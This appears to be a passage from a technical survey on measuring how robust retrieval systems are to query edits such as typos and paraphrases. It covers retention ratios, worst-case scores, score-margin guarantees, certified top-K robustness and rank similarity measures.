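The tolerance δ from Liu and colleagues, introduced earlier, is a limit on the absolute drop. If M(q) is the score for query q at a chosen cut-off, the average over a test set D is

R(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ M(q), over the queries q in D

and a model is δ-robust for that score if

|R(D) − R(D*)| ≤ δ

where D* is an altered test set. For query edits, D* keeps the documents and labels of D and replaces each query with an edited version.

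Such an average can hide large losses on individual queries. Suppose 100 queries all have the example's clean list, and after editing, 71 get the list of edit 1 and 29 get the list of edit 2. Average nDCG@5 rises from 0.651 to 0.653, so the system is δ-robust even for a δ of 0.01, although 29 queries have lost both relevant documents from the top five.

Recall at 5 shows the damage in this case. It falls from 1 to 0.71, because every clean score was already perfect and no query could gain to offset the losses. But gains and losses can cancel out in average recall too. If half the queries change from the clean wording to the wording of edit 2, and the other half change the opposite way, recall falls from 1 to 0 for the first half and rises from 0 to 1 for the second, so the average stays at 0.5.

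One remedy is to average only the losses and count gains as 0. That gives 0.19 for the nDCG case and 0.5 for the recall case. Another is to limit the variance of scores across queries, as a separate definition by Liu and colleagues does. In the nDCG case, the variance is 0.174 for the edited queries and 0 for the clean ones. However, a system that fails on every query also has a variance of 0.

In *Lost in Decoding?*, Mekonnen, Li and colleagues (2026) look for severe failures one query at a time. They study a generative retriever, a model that writes out a document's identifier piece by piece instead of comparing vectors. The model first scores all documents quickly and keeps a shortlist of 1,000 to guide the slower search. They count an edited query as a "plan collapse" if the accuracy of the quick ranking falls by more than a set amount and there is an unusually large change in either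 the top 100 documents on the shortlist or the 100 tokens that most influenced the shortlist.

This test doesn't flag harmless reshuffles because it combines a label-free measure, shortlist overlap, with a labelled one, accuracy. By default, a shortlist counts as changing "unusually much" if its overlap is in the lowest tenth for that kind of edit. About a tenth of queries will therefore meet this condition even if the edit is mild, so the accuracy condition has to separate mild edits from severe ones.

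A fixed δ also favours systems whose scores are already low. Li and colleagues measured an nDCG@10 of 0.044 for BM25 on BrowseComp-Plus. If an edit removed every relevant document from its results, BM25 would still be δ-robust for a δ of 0.05.

### Typos in questions to a language model

*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, by Sezen Perçin and colleagues, reports recall at 5 for retrievers that supply documents to a language model. The study used 1,496 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), 1,494 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, and 378 from the biomedical set BioASQ. The retrievers searched collections of 2.7 to 14.9 million documents.

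The researchers made five versions of each question for each of five kinds of edit. Two kinds added typos to 10% or 25% of the words by replacing characters with their neighbours on the keyboard. For the other three, GPT-4o rewrote the question to be more formal, more ambiguous or padded with redundant information. The table shows recall at 5, in percent, for the dense retriever BGE and a plain version of BM25. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

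| Dataset | Retriever | Clean | 10% typos | 25% typos | Absolute drop, 25% | Retention ratio, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | BGE | 64.59 | 50.04 | 34.35 | 30.24 | 0.53 |
| NQ | BM25 | 35.87 | 25.87 | 17.12 | 18.75 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | BGE | 71.82 | 62.94 | 47.75 | 24.07 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA | BM25 | 60.81 | 54.34 | 41.92 | 18.89 | 0.69 |
| BioASQ | BGE | 36.06 | 30.43 | 27.83 | 8.23 | 0.77 |
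| BioASQ | BM25 | 45.22 | 35.94 | 29.87 | 15.35 | 0.66 |

Perçin and colleagues conclude that keyword search withstands typos better than dense retrieval, but the table supports this only in part. On HotpotQA, BM25 has the smaller absolute drop and keeps a larger share of its score. On NQ, BM25 has the smaller absolute drop, but BGE keeps a larger share of its score. On BioASQ, BGE does better on both measures.

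The scores on edited queries matter most when choosing a system for people who mistype, and BGE's are higher on NQ and HotpotQA. With typos in a quarter of the words, BGE finds nearly as many of the relevant NQ documents as BM25 does with correctly spelled questions. On BioASQ, BM25 loses more than BGE but still scores two points higher. With only 378 questions, that gap could be chance.

The study also tested a second dense retriever, Contriever, and a version of BM25 that searches titles separately. Contriever kept a slightly smaller share of its recall than BGE on all three datasets at a 25% typo rate. Separate title search raised BM25's retention ratio on NQ and BioASQ but lowered it on HotpotQA.

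Other edits hurt different retrievers. Padding a question with redundant information cut BM25's recall on BioASQ from 45.22% to 25.01%, more than the typos did, while BGE's recall fell only from 36.06% to 33.01%. With BM25, each added word raises the scores of documents that contain it. Rewriting questions in a formal tone did little harm to any retriever on most datasets.

The ambiguous rewrites lowered BGE's recall on NQ from 64.59% to 51.60%. Part of that loss may be legitimate. The prompt asked GPT-4o to make the text "unclear to answer", and one of the researchers' examples replaces "rapper" with "artist", which broadens the question. The labels were made for the original, narrower question.

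The experiments also tested whether lost recall led to worse answers. Language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters received the top five documents, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the expected phrase. For BGE with Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between per-question changes in recall and in answer accuracy was 0.40 on NQ with 25% typos and 0.23 on BioASQ.

For redundant wording on BioASQ, that correlation was only 0.05. The change in end-to-end accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.35, with the change in the language model's accuracy when it received only correct documents. The model reads the edited question as well as the documents, so an edit can spoil the answer even when recall stays high.

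### nDCG drops in dense retrievers

Li and colleagues measured relative drops in nDCG@10 for eight dense retrievers on NQ, MS MARCO, HotpotQA and the financial question set FiQA. Misspelled queries separated the retrievers most clearly on MS MARCO. The last column of the table is estimated from the clean score and the approximate drop. All scores are on a 100-point scale.

| Retriever | Clean nDCG@10 | Relative drop | Edited nDCG@10 (estimate) |
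|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 40.7 | 42% | 23.6 |
| BGE-M3 | 38.4 | 17% | 31.9 |
| Qwen3, Linq and GTE | 43.7 to 46.0 | 6% to 12% | 38 to 43 |
| DIVER | 31.4 | 27% | 22.9 |
| ReasonEmbed | 32.3 | 27% | 23.6 |

Contriever dates from 2022. Qwen3, Linq and GTE are newer general-purpose retrievers built on large language models, and they receive a task instruction with each query. Li and colleagues suggest that training on large amounts of noisy web text may explain why these models resist typos, but say their results don't establish this. DIVER and ReasonEmbed are also large and recent, but their developers specialised them for questions that need reasoning.

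The table also shows that the retention ratio can make a weak system look robust. DIVER and Contriever score about the same on misspelled queries, but DIVER keeps 73% of its score and Contriever only 58%, because DIVER scores nine points lower on queries without mistakes. Even a system that returned the same ten documents for every query would have a retention ratio of 1 whenever its clean score was above 0.

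Absolute drops in recall also favour weak systems, because a system cannot lose more recall than it had on the clean queries. The simplest safeguard is to report the clean and edited scores side by side, so readers can calculate any drop or ratio they want.

Retrievers that resisted typos were still vulnerable to synonyms, which lowered every retriever's recall by 22% to 27% on MS MARCO. Paraphrasing lowered recall by 13% to 20% on MS MARCO but only about 3% on HotpotQA.

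Li and colleagues attribute part of this difference to query length, because MS MARCO has the shortest queries of the four datasets and HotpotQA the longest. The effect of paraphrasing on NQ, whose queries average 9.2 words, fell between the effects on those two. Contriever's losses from misspellings also fit this explanation, at 42% on MS MARCO and about 24% on NQ.

Removing stopwords lowered recall by 3% to 10% on MS MARCO, but BGE-M3 lost about 20.5% on NQ and 16% on HotpotQA. Short keyword queries contain few stopwords, so removing them changes little, whereas a full question can lose half its words. These results show that query length alone doesn't explain the losses, and the share of the query that an edit changes seems a better explanation. The datasets also differ in subject and in how the questions arose, so a cleaner test would compare short and long queries within one dataset.

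The ranking of the retrievers also depended on the edit. Contriever, the worst on misspellings, lost only about 3% on NQ when two words swapped places, a smaller drop than several of the newer models had. BGE-M3 was the most vulnerable to stopword removal on NQ and HotpotQA. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the drops separately for each kind of edit and each dataset, rather than combining them into one robustness score.

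Within the Qwen3 family, larger retrievers held up better against query edits. On NQ, misspelling lowered the score of the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) by 17.4% and that of the largest (8 billion) by 10.1%. The benefit of size was weaker and less regular for reordering and paraphrasing.

### Good documents without a label

Because unlabelled passages count as irrelevant, an edit can lower all these scores merely by replacing a labelled passage with an equally relevant unlabelled one. This could be common. According to statistics that Li and colleagues compiled, the standard MS MARCO test queries have an average of 1.1 labelled relevant passages each. Two smaller query sets, from the 2019 and 2020 TREC evaluations, search the same 8.8 million passages and average 95.4 and 66.8. The queries differ, but the collection is unlikely to hold 60 to 90 times as many relevant passages for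 each TREC query as for each standard one. Most of the relevant passages for the standard queries are probably unlabelled.

Suppose ten passages answer a query equally well and only one has a label. If the clean list contains the labelled passage and the edited list contains five of the others, recall at 5 falls from 1 to 0, though the user is just as well served. The reverse can also happen, and if both lists were random draws from the ten, gains and losses would cancel on average. But missing labels exaggerate the harm from edits if the labelled passage is more likely to appear for the original wording. This is likely when annotators judged passages that a search system had returned for that wording, or when developers trained the retriever on similar pairs of queries and labelled passages.

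Li and colleagues tested query edits on four datasets with between 1.1 and 2.6 labelled documents per query. Some of the 22% to 27% recall loss from synonyms may therefore be harmless, because a good unlabelled passage replaced a labelled one. Measuring how much would require new relevance judgements.

Testing on the densely labelled queries reduces the problem but creates others. The 2019 set has only 43 queries and the 2020 set 54, so a few unusual queries can noticeably move the average. Recall at 5 is also nearly useless on these sets because five results can cover only about 5% of 95 relevant passages, so nDCG is the better score. A simpler precaution for any dataset is to report how many of the top k documents are unjudged before and after the edit. If that number rises sharply, the drop in recall is less trustworthy.

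### The effect of the cut-off

The choice of k can decide whether an edit does any damage at all. The table gives recall at each cut-off in the example.

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edit 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Edit 2 sharply reduces recall at k = 5 but does not reduce it at k = 7. Its retention ratio is undefined at k = 1 because the clean query's first result isn't relevant. Edit 1 doubles recall at k = 3 and leaves it unchanged at k = 5.

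As with overlap, a higher k usually makes a system look more robust. But Perçin and colleagues tested several cut-offs and found that the edits still lowered recall when the retrievers returned more documents. Most of the additional documents are irrelevant, which is a drawback when they are passed to a language model.

Scores that give credit for lower ranks reduce the effect of the cut-off. Edit 2 has a retention ratio of 0 for nDCG@5 but 0.65 for nDCG@10, because B and D are still in the top ten, at ranks 6 and 7. Another common score, MRR@10, is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, or 0 if the top ten contains none. It falls from 1/2 to 1/6 for edit 2, a ratio of 0.33. Edit 2 therefore lowers recall at 5 by 100%, MRR@10 by 67% and nDCG@10 by 35%, and leaves recall at 10 unchanged.

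### Random edits and altered documents reported as attacks

Some papers also use "adversarial" in the loose sense described earlier when they report drops and retention ratios. *Hypencoder Revisited* (2026) tests a retriever that builds a small scoring network for each query, and reports the relative drops under the heading "Adversarial Robustness". The edits are five generic changes modelled on those of Penha and colleagues, such as misspellings and paraphrases. The experiment does test whether the scoring network makes the retriever more sensitive to ordinary variation, and the drops showed no systematic sign that it does. But average accuracy over random edits is at best an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

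Perçin and colleagues call their edits "perturbations" and present them as likely user behaviour, which is more accurate than calling them adversarial. They report averages, although their five versions of each question would also allow a stricter score that counts only the worst version.

A retention ratio may not concern queries at all. Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, a benchmark for models that turn text into vectors, leave the queries unchanged and add 18 altered versions of every document to the collection. The alterations include random capital letters, shuffled sentences, inserted filler text and deleted passages. The researchers then divide nDCG@10 on the altered collection by nDCG@10 on the original and combine the ratios x₁ to xₙ for the different alterations with a harmonic mean:

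H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

They chose the harmonic mean because one bad result lowers it much more than it lowers an ordinary average. For ratios of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 and the harmonic mean is 0.25. The harmonic mean approaches 0 as any ratio does, so it is close to a worst-case score over the chosen alterations. The same formula would suit query edits, but it would not show which edit caused a low score.

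OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had the best retrieval score on the benchmark, 0.457, and BM25 scored 0.240. Goel and colleagues say the best model retained 45.7% of its effectiveness "under adversarial noise". However, the alterations were not optimised against the models, and the score can't be compared with a query-side ratio such as BGE's 0.53 on NQ.

Missing labels could also affect this ratio. A copy of a relevant document still answers the query if it has random capital letters or a little filler text at the end. Suppose three such copies push the original from rank 1 to rank 4, and the evaluation counts them as irrelevant. For a query with one document labeled relevant, nDCG@10 would fall from 1 to 0.43, although all four results contain the answer.

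## Worst cases, score margins and guarantees

Each measure so far gives one value for one edited query. An evaluator who tries several edits of the same query must also decide how to combine the values. Averaging them estimates what happens after an ordinary mistake or rewording, while taking the worst one estimates what an attacker could achieve. For N queries with m edits each,

average score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1/m) × Σⱼ M(i, j)

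worst-case score = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ M(i, j)

where M(i, j) is the score after edit j of query i, and higher is better.

If each edit independently has a 5% chance of changing a query's first result, the chance that 20 edits all leave it in place is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. At least one edit would therefore change the first result for about 64% of queries.

| Edits tried per query | Average top-1 retention | Worst-case top-1 retention |
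|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.006 |

Worst-case retention scores are comparable only when teams try the same number of edits. One team could report 0.77 and another 0.006 for the same system, only because the second team tried more edits.

In practice, the effects of different edits to the same query are not independent, because some queries are more fragile than others. If 5% of queries lose their first result after any edit and the rest never do, the worst-case score stays at 0.95 however many edits the evaluator tries. Plotting the worst-case score against the number of edits shows how failures are spread across queries, which neither score shows alone. A curve that soon levels off points to a few fragile queries, and one that keeps falling means that most queries have some edit that breaks them. Evaluators can also average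 the scores for the worst tenth of each query's edits. This average settles as the number of random edits grows, whereas a minimum can only fall or stay the same.

The worst edit also depends on the measure. In the example, edit 1 is worst for top-1 retention and edit 2 is worst for recall at 5. Minimising each measure separately gives 0 for both, although neither edit causes both failures. It is better to pick the worst edit by one measure and report the other measures for that edit.

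Li and colleagues use both approaches in one paper, testing random query edits and optimised planted documents, which represent different levels of threat. They left BM25 out of both tests, partly because it has no trainable parameters, so a gradient-based attack has no gradients to use. An attacker could still target BM25 by trying edits one at a time.

### Failed attacks and complete checks

The true worst edit is at least as damaging as the worst one a search finds. If an attack fails, there may be no damaging edit, or the search may have missed one.

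For small sets of edits, an evaluator can find the worst case by trying them all. A query of 40 characters has at most 40 versions with one character deleted, 780 with two deleted and 9,880 with three deleted. (There are fewer if letters repeat, because deleting either "t" from "butter" gives the same string.) Checking all three sets for 1,000 such queries takes up to 10.7 million searches, which is many but feasible, since the system encodes the documents only once. Replacements are more numerous. If all 40 characters are letters, there are 1,000 ways to replace one with another letter and 487,500 ways to replace two.

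A complete check proves that no edit in the set changes the results, but only for one version of the model and one collection. Adding a document could change the outcome. The set also includes edits that change the query's meaning, such as changing "hp 364 ink" to "hp 34 ink", so a person still has to review the edits that damaged the results.

The number of possible versions grows much faster with synonym substitutions. A six-word query with ten choices for each word has a million versions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* that documents have far more. The MS MARCO passages they used average about 58 words. With only one synonym per word, a passage of that length would have about 290 quadrillion versions. That is too many to test one by one, so any guarantee covering all of them has to be proved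 mathematically.

### How far an edit can move the scores

For a dense retriever, a simple condition guarantees that an edit cannot change the top-k set. Let q and q′ be the unit vectors of the clean and edited queries, and d the unit vector of a document. The score is the dot product of the query and document vectors.

1. The edit changes the document's score by q′·d − q·d, which equals (q′ − q)·d.
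2. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. Since d has length 1, the score changes by at most Δ, the distance between q and q′.
3. If sₖ is the clean score of the document at rank k, every document in the top k still scores at least sₖ − Δ after the edit.
4. Every other document scores at most sₖ₊₁ + Δ.
5. The top-k set therefore cannot change if sₖ − Δ is greater than sₖ₊₁ + Δ, which means that the score margin sₖ − sₖ₊₁ is greater than 2Δ.

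The distance Δ equals √(2 − 2c), the limit given earlier for query vectors with a cosine similarity of c. If c is 0.98, Δ is 0.2 and the required margin is 0.4. The condition guarantees that the same documents stay in the top k, but their order can still change.

*Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (Ricci, Biondi and Pernici, 2026) applies the same reasoning to model upgrades, where a new model encodes the queries and the old document vectors stay in place. *PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026), a proposed design for retrieval systems, proves a general version for scores that change by at most ε and recommends reporting the margin at the cut-off.

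### A tighter limit for pairs of documents

The 2Δ condition is pessimistic because it allows for one document's score falling by the full Δ while a lower-ranked document's score rises by the full Δ. This can happen only if the two documents' vectors point in opposite directions. Documents near the top of the same list are usually similar, so their scores tend to rise and fall together.

To use this, consider the lead of document a over document b, which is q·(a − b). The edit changes the lead by (q′ − q)·(a − b), which is at most

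Δ × ‖a − b‖

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two document vectors. If the documents have a cosine similarity of 0.9, that distance is √0.2, or 0.447. With Δ at 0.2, b cannot overtake a if a leads by more than 0.2 × 0.447 = 0.089, less than a quarter of the 0.4 in the general condition. The table gives the lead that a needs for several kinds of edit and of rival.

| Similarity of the two documents | Query similarity 0.95 | Query similarity 0.98 | Query similarity 0.999 |
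|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.141 | 0.089 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 0.245 | 0.155 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.316 | 0.200 | 0.045 |
| Any (general condition) | 0.632 | 0.400 | 0.089 |

To guarantee the whole top-k set, an evaluator has to compare every document in it with every document outside it. Checking only the document at rank k + 1 is not enough. Suppose the last document in the top k leads a near-copy (similarity 0.9) by 0.10 and a less similar document (0.5) by 0.15. If the edited query has a similarity of 0.98 to the original, the first lead can shrink by at most 0.089 and the second by at most 0.2, so the near-copy cannot overtake but the other document could. The evaluator can skip any document that trails the last one in the top k by more than 2Δ.

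### Score margins in practice

Measurements of real score margins come from work on quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) recorded how far the first result's score led the second's in models rounded to four bits. The text figures are for the Qwen3 retriever, and the image figures are for CLIP, which searches for photographs that match a caption.

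| System | Lead of first result over second | Share of queries with at least that lead |
|---|---|---|
| Text search, Qwen3 | 0.085 | 11.3% |
| Text search, Qwen3 | 0.139 | 4.8% |
| Image search, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.045 | 15.7% |
| Image search, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.063 | 7.8% |
| Image search, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.057 | 1.5% |

At a query similarity of 0.98, the general condition requires a lead of 0.4, so it would guarantee the first result for fewer than 5% of the text queries, and probably almost none. If the runner-up has a similarity of 0.9 to the first result, the pairwise limit is 0.089. That would cover at most about a tenth of the queries, provided no other document breaks its own limit.

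Stability is probably harder to guarantee for longer lists, because document scores tend to be closer together further down a ranking. After rounding to four bits, CLIP ViT-L/14 kept its first result for 75% of captions but the same five images in its top five for only 12%.

However, failing the condition is weak evidence that the results will change. Zhou and colleagues compared each query's lead with the lead needed to guarantee the same results, which is twice the largest score change that rounding caused. They tested six text retrievers, four collections and six rounding methods.

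| Lead as a share of the lead needed | Cases | First result changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 16,508 | 53.0% |
| 5% to 10% | 11,069 | 30.5% |
| 10% to 20% | 14,175 | 13.9% |
| 20% to 50% | 16,011 | 1.9% |
| 50% to 100% | 5,715 | 0.0% |
| 100% or more | 2,097 | 0.0% |

Only the cases in the last row, about 3% of the total, meet the condition. But queries with half the required lead were also safe in practice, and the share of changed results falls steadily as the lead grows. The margin is much more useful for sorting queries by fragility than for proving that a particular query is safe.

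The likely reason is that the limit describes the worst possible direction of movement, straight from the leading document towards its rival. In 768 dimensions, a movement in a random direction typically changes the lead by about 1/28 of the limit (1/√768), which would turn 0.089 into 0.003. Real query vectors don't spread evenly over all their dimensions. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of transformer models where the vectors effectively occupied 20 to 60 dimensions. With 40, the typical change would be about 0.014. An attacker who tries many edits can look for one that moves the vector in a damaging direction, which is why average and worst-case scores can differ so much.

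Rounding usually changes the document vectors as well as the query vectors, whereas a query edit changes only the query vector. Zhou and colleagues also tested a set-up that is mathematically closer to an edit, in which they rounded only the model that encodes queries, so the document vectors stayed fixed. The first result changed for 15% of captions with CLIP ViT-L/14 and 27% with ViT-B/32.

They also built a statistical check that needs no relevance labels. They ran the original and rounded models on a sample of queries and recorded, for each query, the most that rounding shifted the lead of the rounded model's first result over any other document. They used these values to set a threshold and trusted a new query's first result only if its lead reached that threshold. The method guarantees that the chance that a query passes the check and still has a changed first result is at most α, a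 level chosen in advance.

With α at 10%, 11.3% of the text queries passed, and none of their results had changed. The formal guarantee is much weaker, because up to 10% of all queries may pass wrongly, which could be most of those that passed. With α at 1%, 4.8% passed, so about a fifth of those could be wrong. When Zhou and colleagues based the threshold on the general 2ε condition, no query passed.

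The same check would work for query edits if the evaluator drew the sample edits and the later edits in the same way. It would not work against someone who searches for damaging edits, because those edits would not resemble the sample.

### Why one letter can move a query a long way

An evaluator who already has the edited query's vector can run the search and look at the results, so they don't need a margin condition. The condition would be far more useful if Δ had a known upper limit across all edits within a budget, such as all one-letter changes, but text encoders have no such limit built in.

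A small edit to an image changes the model's numerical input only slightly, because the budget limits how much each pixel can change. Text models first split a query into word pieces and look up a vector for each piece. "Lisbon" may be a single piece, while "Lisbn" may become two, such as "Lis" and "bn", whose vectors need not be close to the vector for "Lisbon". Later layers combine all the pieces, so the changed ones can also affect how the model represents "cheap" and "flights".

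Training on misspelt queries can make large movements of the query vector rarer, but it doesn't rule them out. Some one-letter edits should have a large effect because they change the meaning, as with "ileum" (part of the small intestine) and "ilium" (part of the hip bone). The only limit that holds for every edit is that two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. This limit is too loose to guarantee stable results, because it leads to a required margin of 4 when the largest possible margin is 2.

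An evaluator can get a guaranteed limit on Δ for a small set of edits by encoding every edited query and taking the largest Δ. For single deletions in a 40-character query, that takes 40 encodings and one comparison with the margin, with no extra searches. Given the margins in the table, though, this check would rarely prove that the top-k results are stable, and the evaluator would usually have to run the 40 searches anyway.

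### Certified top-K robustness

Researchers who study document attacks have found a way to create the missing limit. Wu and colleagues call a ranking model *certified top-K robust* for a query if an attacker cannot move any document ranked below K into the top K by replacing any or all of its words with synonyms.

Their method replaces the model's score with an average over many random versions of the document, in which each word may turn into one of its close neighbours in meaning. This technique is called randomised smoothing. It works because an original document and its attacked copy produce largely the same random versions, so their average scores cannot be far apart. With scores between 0 and 1, the attack can raise the average by at most

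o = 1 − o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × …

where each factor is the smallest share of neighbours that a word has in common with any of its synonyms. If five words share 98% of their neighbours and the rest share all of them, o is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 0.096. The certificate holds if the margin between ranks K and K + 1 is greater than the largest o among the lower documents.

The margin needs to exceed o only once, not twice as with Δ, because only the attacked document's score moves.

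Computing the exact average would take too long, so Wu and colleagues estimated it from 1,000 random versions. Their certificates therefore hold with at least 95% confidence, and the margin also has to cover an estimation error of 0.086. They tested 200 queries, with 100 candidate documents each, on two MS MARCO collections. The table shows the percentage of queries that received a certificate for BERT, a neural ranking model, and for BM25.

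| K | BERT, documents | BERT, passages | BM25, documents | BM25, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

These percentages are lower limits, because a query without a certificate may still be safe. Attack tests can instead overstate safety, because a query that survived an attack may still be vulnerable. The certificates apply to the smoothed model, which is less accurate than the original. On the document collection, smoothing lowered BERT's MRR@10 from 0.443 to 0.364 with extra training on randomly altered documents, and to 0.226 without it.

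The guarantee doesn't cover edits to documents already in the top K, so the owner of the fifth result could still rewrite the page and move it to first place. This explains why BERT's rankings were certified for 15% of passage queries at K = 5 but only 7.5% at K = 4. For many queries, the fifth document could climb into the top four, but no lower document could reach the top five. Wu and colleagues leave protecting the order within the top K to future work.

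Documents below the cut-off can also move up without entering the top K. When Wu and colleagues attacked documents for queries with a top-10 certificate, 40% of the targets still rose in the ranking. That figure probably comes from about six queries, since only 3% of the 200 queries had such a certificate.

Most importantly, the certificate doesn't cover query edits, because it holds only while the query stays the same. Wu and colleagues leave query attacks for later research. *RobustMask* (2025) adapts their definition to a defence that hides random words instead of replacing them, but it too covers word substitutions in documents, not queries.

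The smoothing argument should extend to queries. The system would average each document's score over random versions of the query, and the margin would have to exceed 2o, because an edit can change the scores of both the leading documents and their rivals. For a six-word query in which each word shares 98% of its neighbours, o is 0.114 and the required margin is 0.23. Smoothing queries would probably harm accuracy more than smoothing documents does, since each word carries more of a short query's meaning.

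### When nearest-neighbour search is stable

A separate line of theory concerns whole collections of vectors. A nearest-neighbour search, in the definition that Beyer and colleagues gave in 1999, is unstable if the farthest document is hardly any farther from the query than the nearest one as the number of dimensions grows. In that situation, a slight movement of the query can reorder everything. Lakshman and colleagues set out the standard test, which uses the relative variance of the distances:

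relative variance = variance of the distance / (average distance)²

The search is unstable if this shrinks to 0 as dimensions are added, and stable if it doesn't and the collection is large enough.

Vectors of independent random numbers fail the test. With coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average distance between two vectors grows from about 4.4 in 10 dimensions to 39 in 768, but the standard deviation stays at about 1, so the relative variance falls from 0.05 to 0.0007. Lopez Fune (2026) reached a similar conclusion from experiments on synthetic vectors in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*. The gap between the best and second-best cosine scores shrinks as dimensions are added, so smaller disturbances can reorder the results. A carefully aimed movement of fixed length keeps its full effect, but the effect of a random one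 shrinks at a similar rate to the gap, so extra dimensions need not make random edits more harmful.

Trained models don't produce random vectors. Lakshman and colleagues examined ColBERT, a retriever that stores one vector for each word piece, on five datasets. Even for the query vector with the least contrast, the farthest document vector was between 1.91 and 2.59 times as far away as the nearest, depending on the dataset. ColBERT scores a document by finding the closest document vector for each query vector and adding up the distances. They also proved that this method keeps the search stable under certain conditions. Averaging all the distances can destroy stability, because differences between documents may cancel out.

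Stability in this sense does not guarantee stable top-k results. If two near-copies are almost the same distance from the query, any small edit may swap them, even when the farthest document is twice as far away. Lakshman and colleagues' result for filtered search has the same limitation. They show that adding a large enough penalty to documents that fail a filter, such as "free shipping", can make an unstable search stable. The penalty separates matching products from the rest, but it does not separate the matching products, which are the ones a shopper sees, from one another.

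*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) examines how large the margin between relevant and irrelevant documents can be for a given number of dimensions, and treats that margin as protection against small changes in the data. But a wide margin of this kind would not stop relevant documents from swapping places with each other.

The theory is useful in practice for approximate search, which most large systems rely on. In an experiment with a million synthetic vectors, Lakshman and colleagues found that two common approximate indexes missed more of the true nearest neighbours as dimensions were added to unstable data, but not when the vectors formed clear clusters. Margin conditions assume an exact search, so an approximate index can drop a document after an edit even when the margin guarantees that its score is still high enough for the top k. An evaluator who sees a result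 disappear should therefore repeat the search exactly before attributing the change to the retriever.

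## Stability compared with clean accuracy

Measuring clean accuracy requires relevance labels, while measuring stability does not. An edit that barely changes the results cannot change their accuracy by much, but an edit that leaves accuracy unchanged may still change the results. The limits below assume that the edit does not change what the user is looking for.

Query edits can change a system's precision at 1 by at most the share of queries whose first result changed, which is 1 minus top-1 retention. An edit that keeps a query's first result leaves its precision at 1 unchanged, and any other edit changes it by at most 1. With a retention of 0.9, a system with a precision at 1 of 0.40 on the clean queries must score between 0.30 and 0.50 on the edited ones.

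Recall at k for a query with R relevant documents can change by at most (k − o)/R, where o is the number of documents that the two lists share:

1. Suppose a of the shared documents are relevant. They count towards recall in both lists.
2. Each list also has k − o documents of its own. Let c of them be relevant in the clean list and e in the edited list.
3. Recall is (a + c)/R before the edit and (a + e)/R after it, so it changes by (e − c)/R.
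4. Both c and e lie between 0 and k − o, so the change cannot exceed (k − o)/R in either direction.

In the example, k is 5, o is 3 and R is 2 for both edits, so the limit is 1. Edit 2 reaches it by replacing both relevant documents. Edit 1 replaces only irrelevant ones, so recall doesn't change.

How useful the limit is depends on R, the number of relevant documents. Most MS MARCO queries have one passage labelled relevant, so replacing a single document can take recall from 1 to 0. With 95 relevant documents, replacing four of the top ten changes recall at 10 by at most 0.04, but the highest possible recall at 10 is only 0.105.

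### Maximized effectiveness difference

nDCG and similar scores also depend on the order of the results, so counting shared documents is not enough. Tan and Clarke (2014), in *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures based on Maximized Effectiveness Difference*, proposed a general method. Given two result lists and an accuracy score, they look for the relevance labels that would make the two lists' scores differ most. The resulting gap is the maximized effectiveness difference, or MED. For precision at k, it is exactly 1 minus overlap at k.

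The worst labels are easy to find for scores that add up a discount for each relevant document, such as DCG. An evaluator marks a document as relevant if it appears only in the clean list or ranks higher there than in the edited list, and marks all others as irrelevant. For edit 1, the worst labels make A, C and E relevant, for a DCG@5 gap of 0.369 + 0.5 + 0.387 = 1.256. For edit 2, they make B and D relevant, for a gap of 0.631 + 0.431 = 1.062. B and D are also the relevant documents in the example's real labels, so edit 2 causes the largest DCG@5 drop possible for its list.

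nDCG complicates matters because its divisor, IDCG, depends on how many relevant documents the collection holds. Without labels, nobody knows that number. Tan and Clarke assume that it is unlimited.

| | Edit 1 | Edit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible change in DCG@5 | 1.256 | 1.062 |
| Actual change in DCG@5 | +0.438 | −1.062 |
| Largest change in nDCG@5, unlimited relevant documents | 0.426 | 0.360 |
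| Largest change in nDCG@5, two relevant documents | 0.544 | 0.651 |
| Actual change in nDCG@5 | +0.269 | −0.651 |

Edit 2's actual loss of 0.651 is well above the supposed maximum of 0.360, because the example has only two relevant documents. Tan and Clarke acknowledge that their version for nDCG is a distance between lists and no longer a true maximum. They suggest using any knowledge of the number of relevant documents, but leave that for future work. In the example, this knowledge also changes which edit looks more dangerous.

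A few labels can lower the limit substantially. If an assessor marks C, E, F and G as irrelevant, the largest possible change in DCG@5 from edit 1 drops from 1.256 to 0.438, which is the actual change. An evaluator with a small labelling budget should probably start with documents that appear in only one of the two lists.

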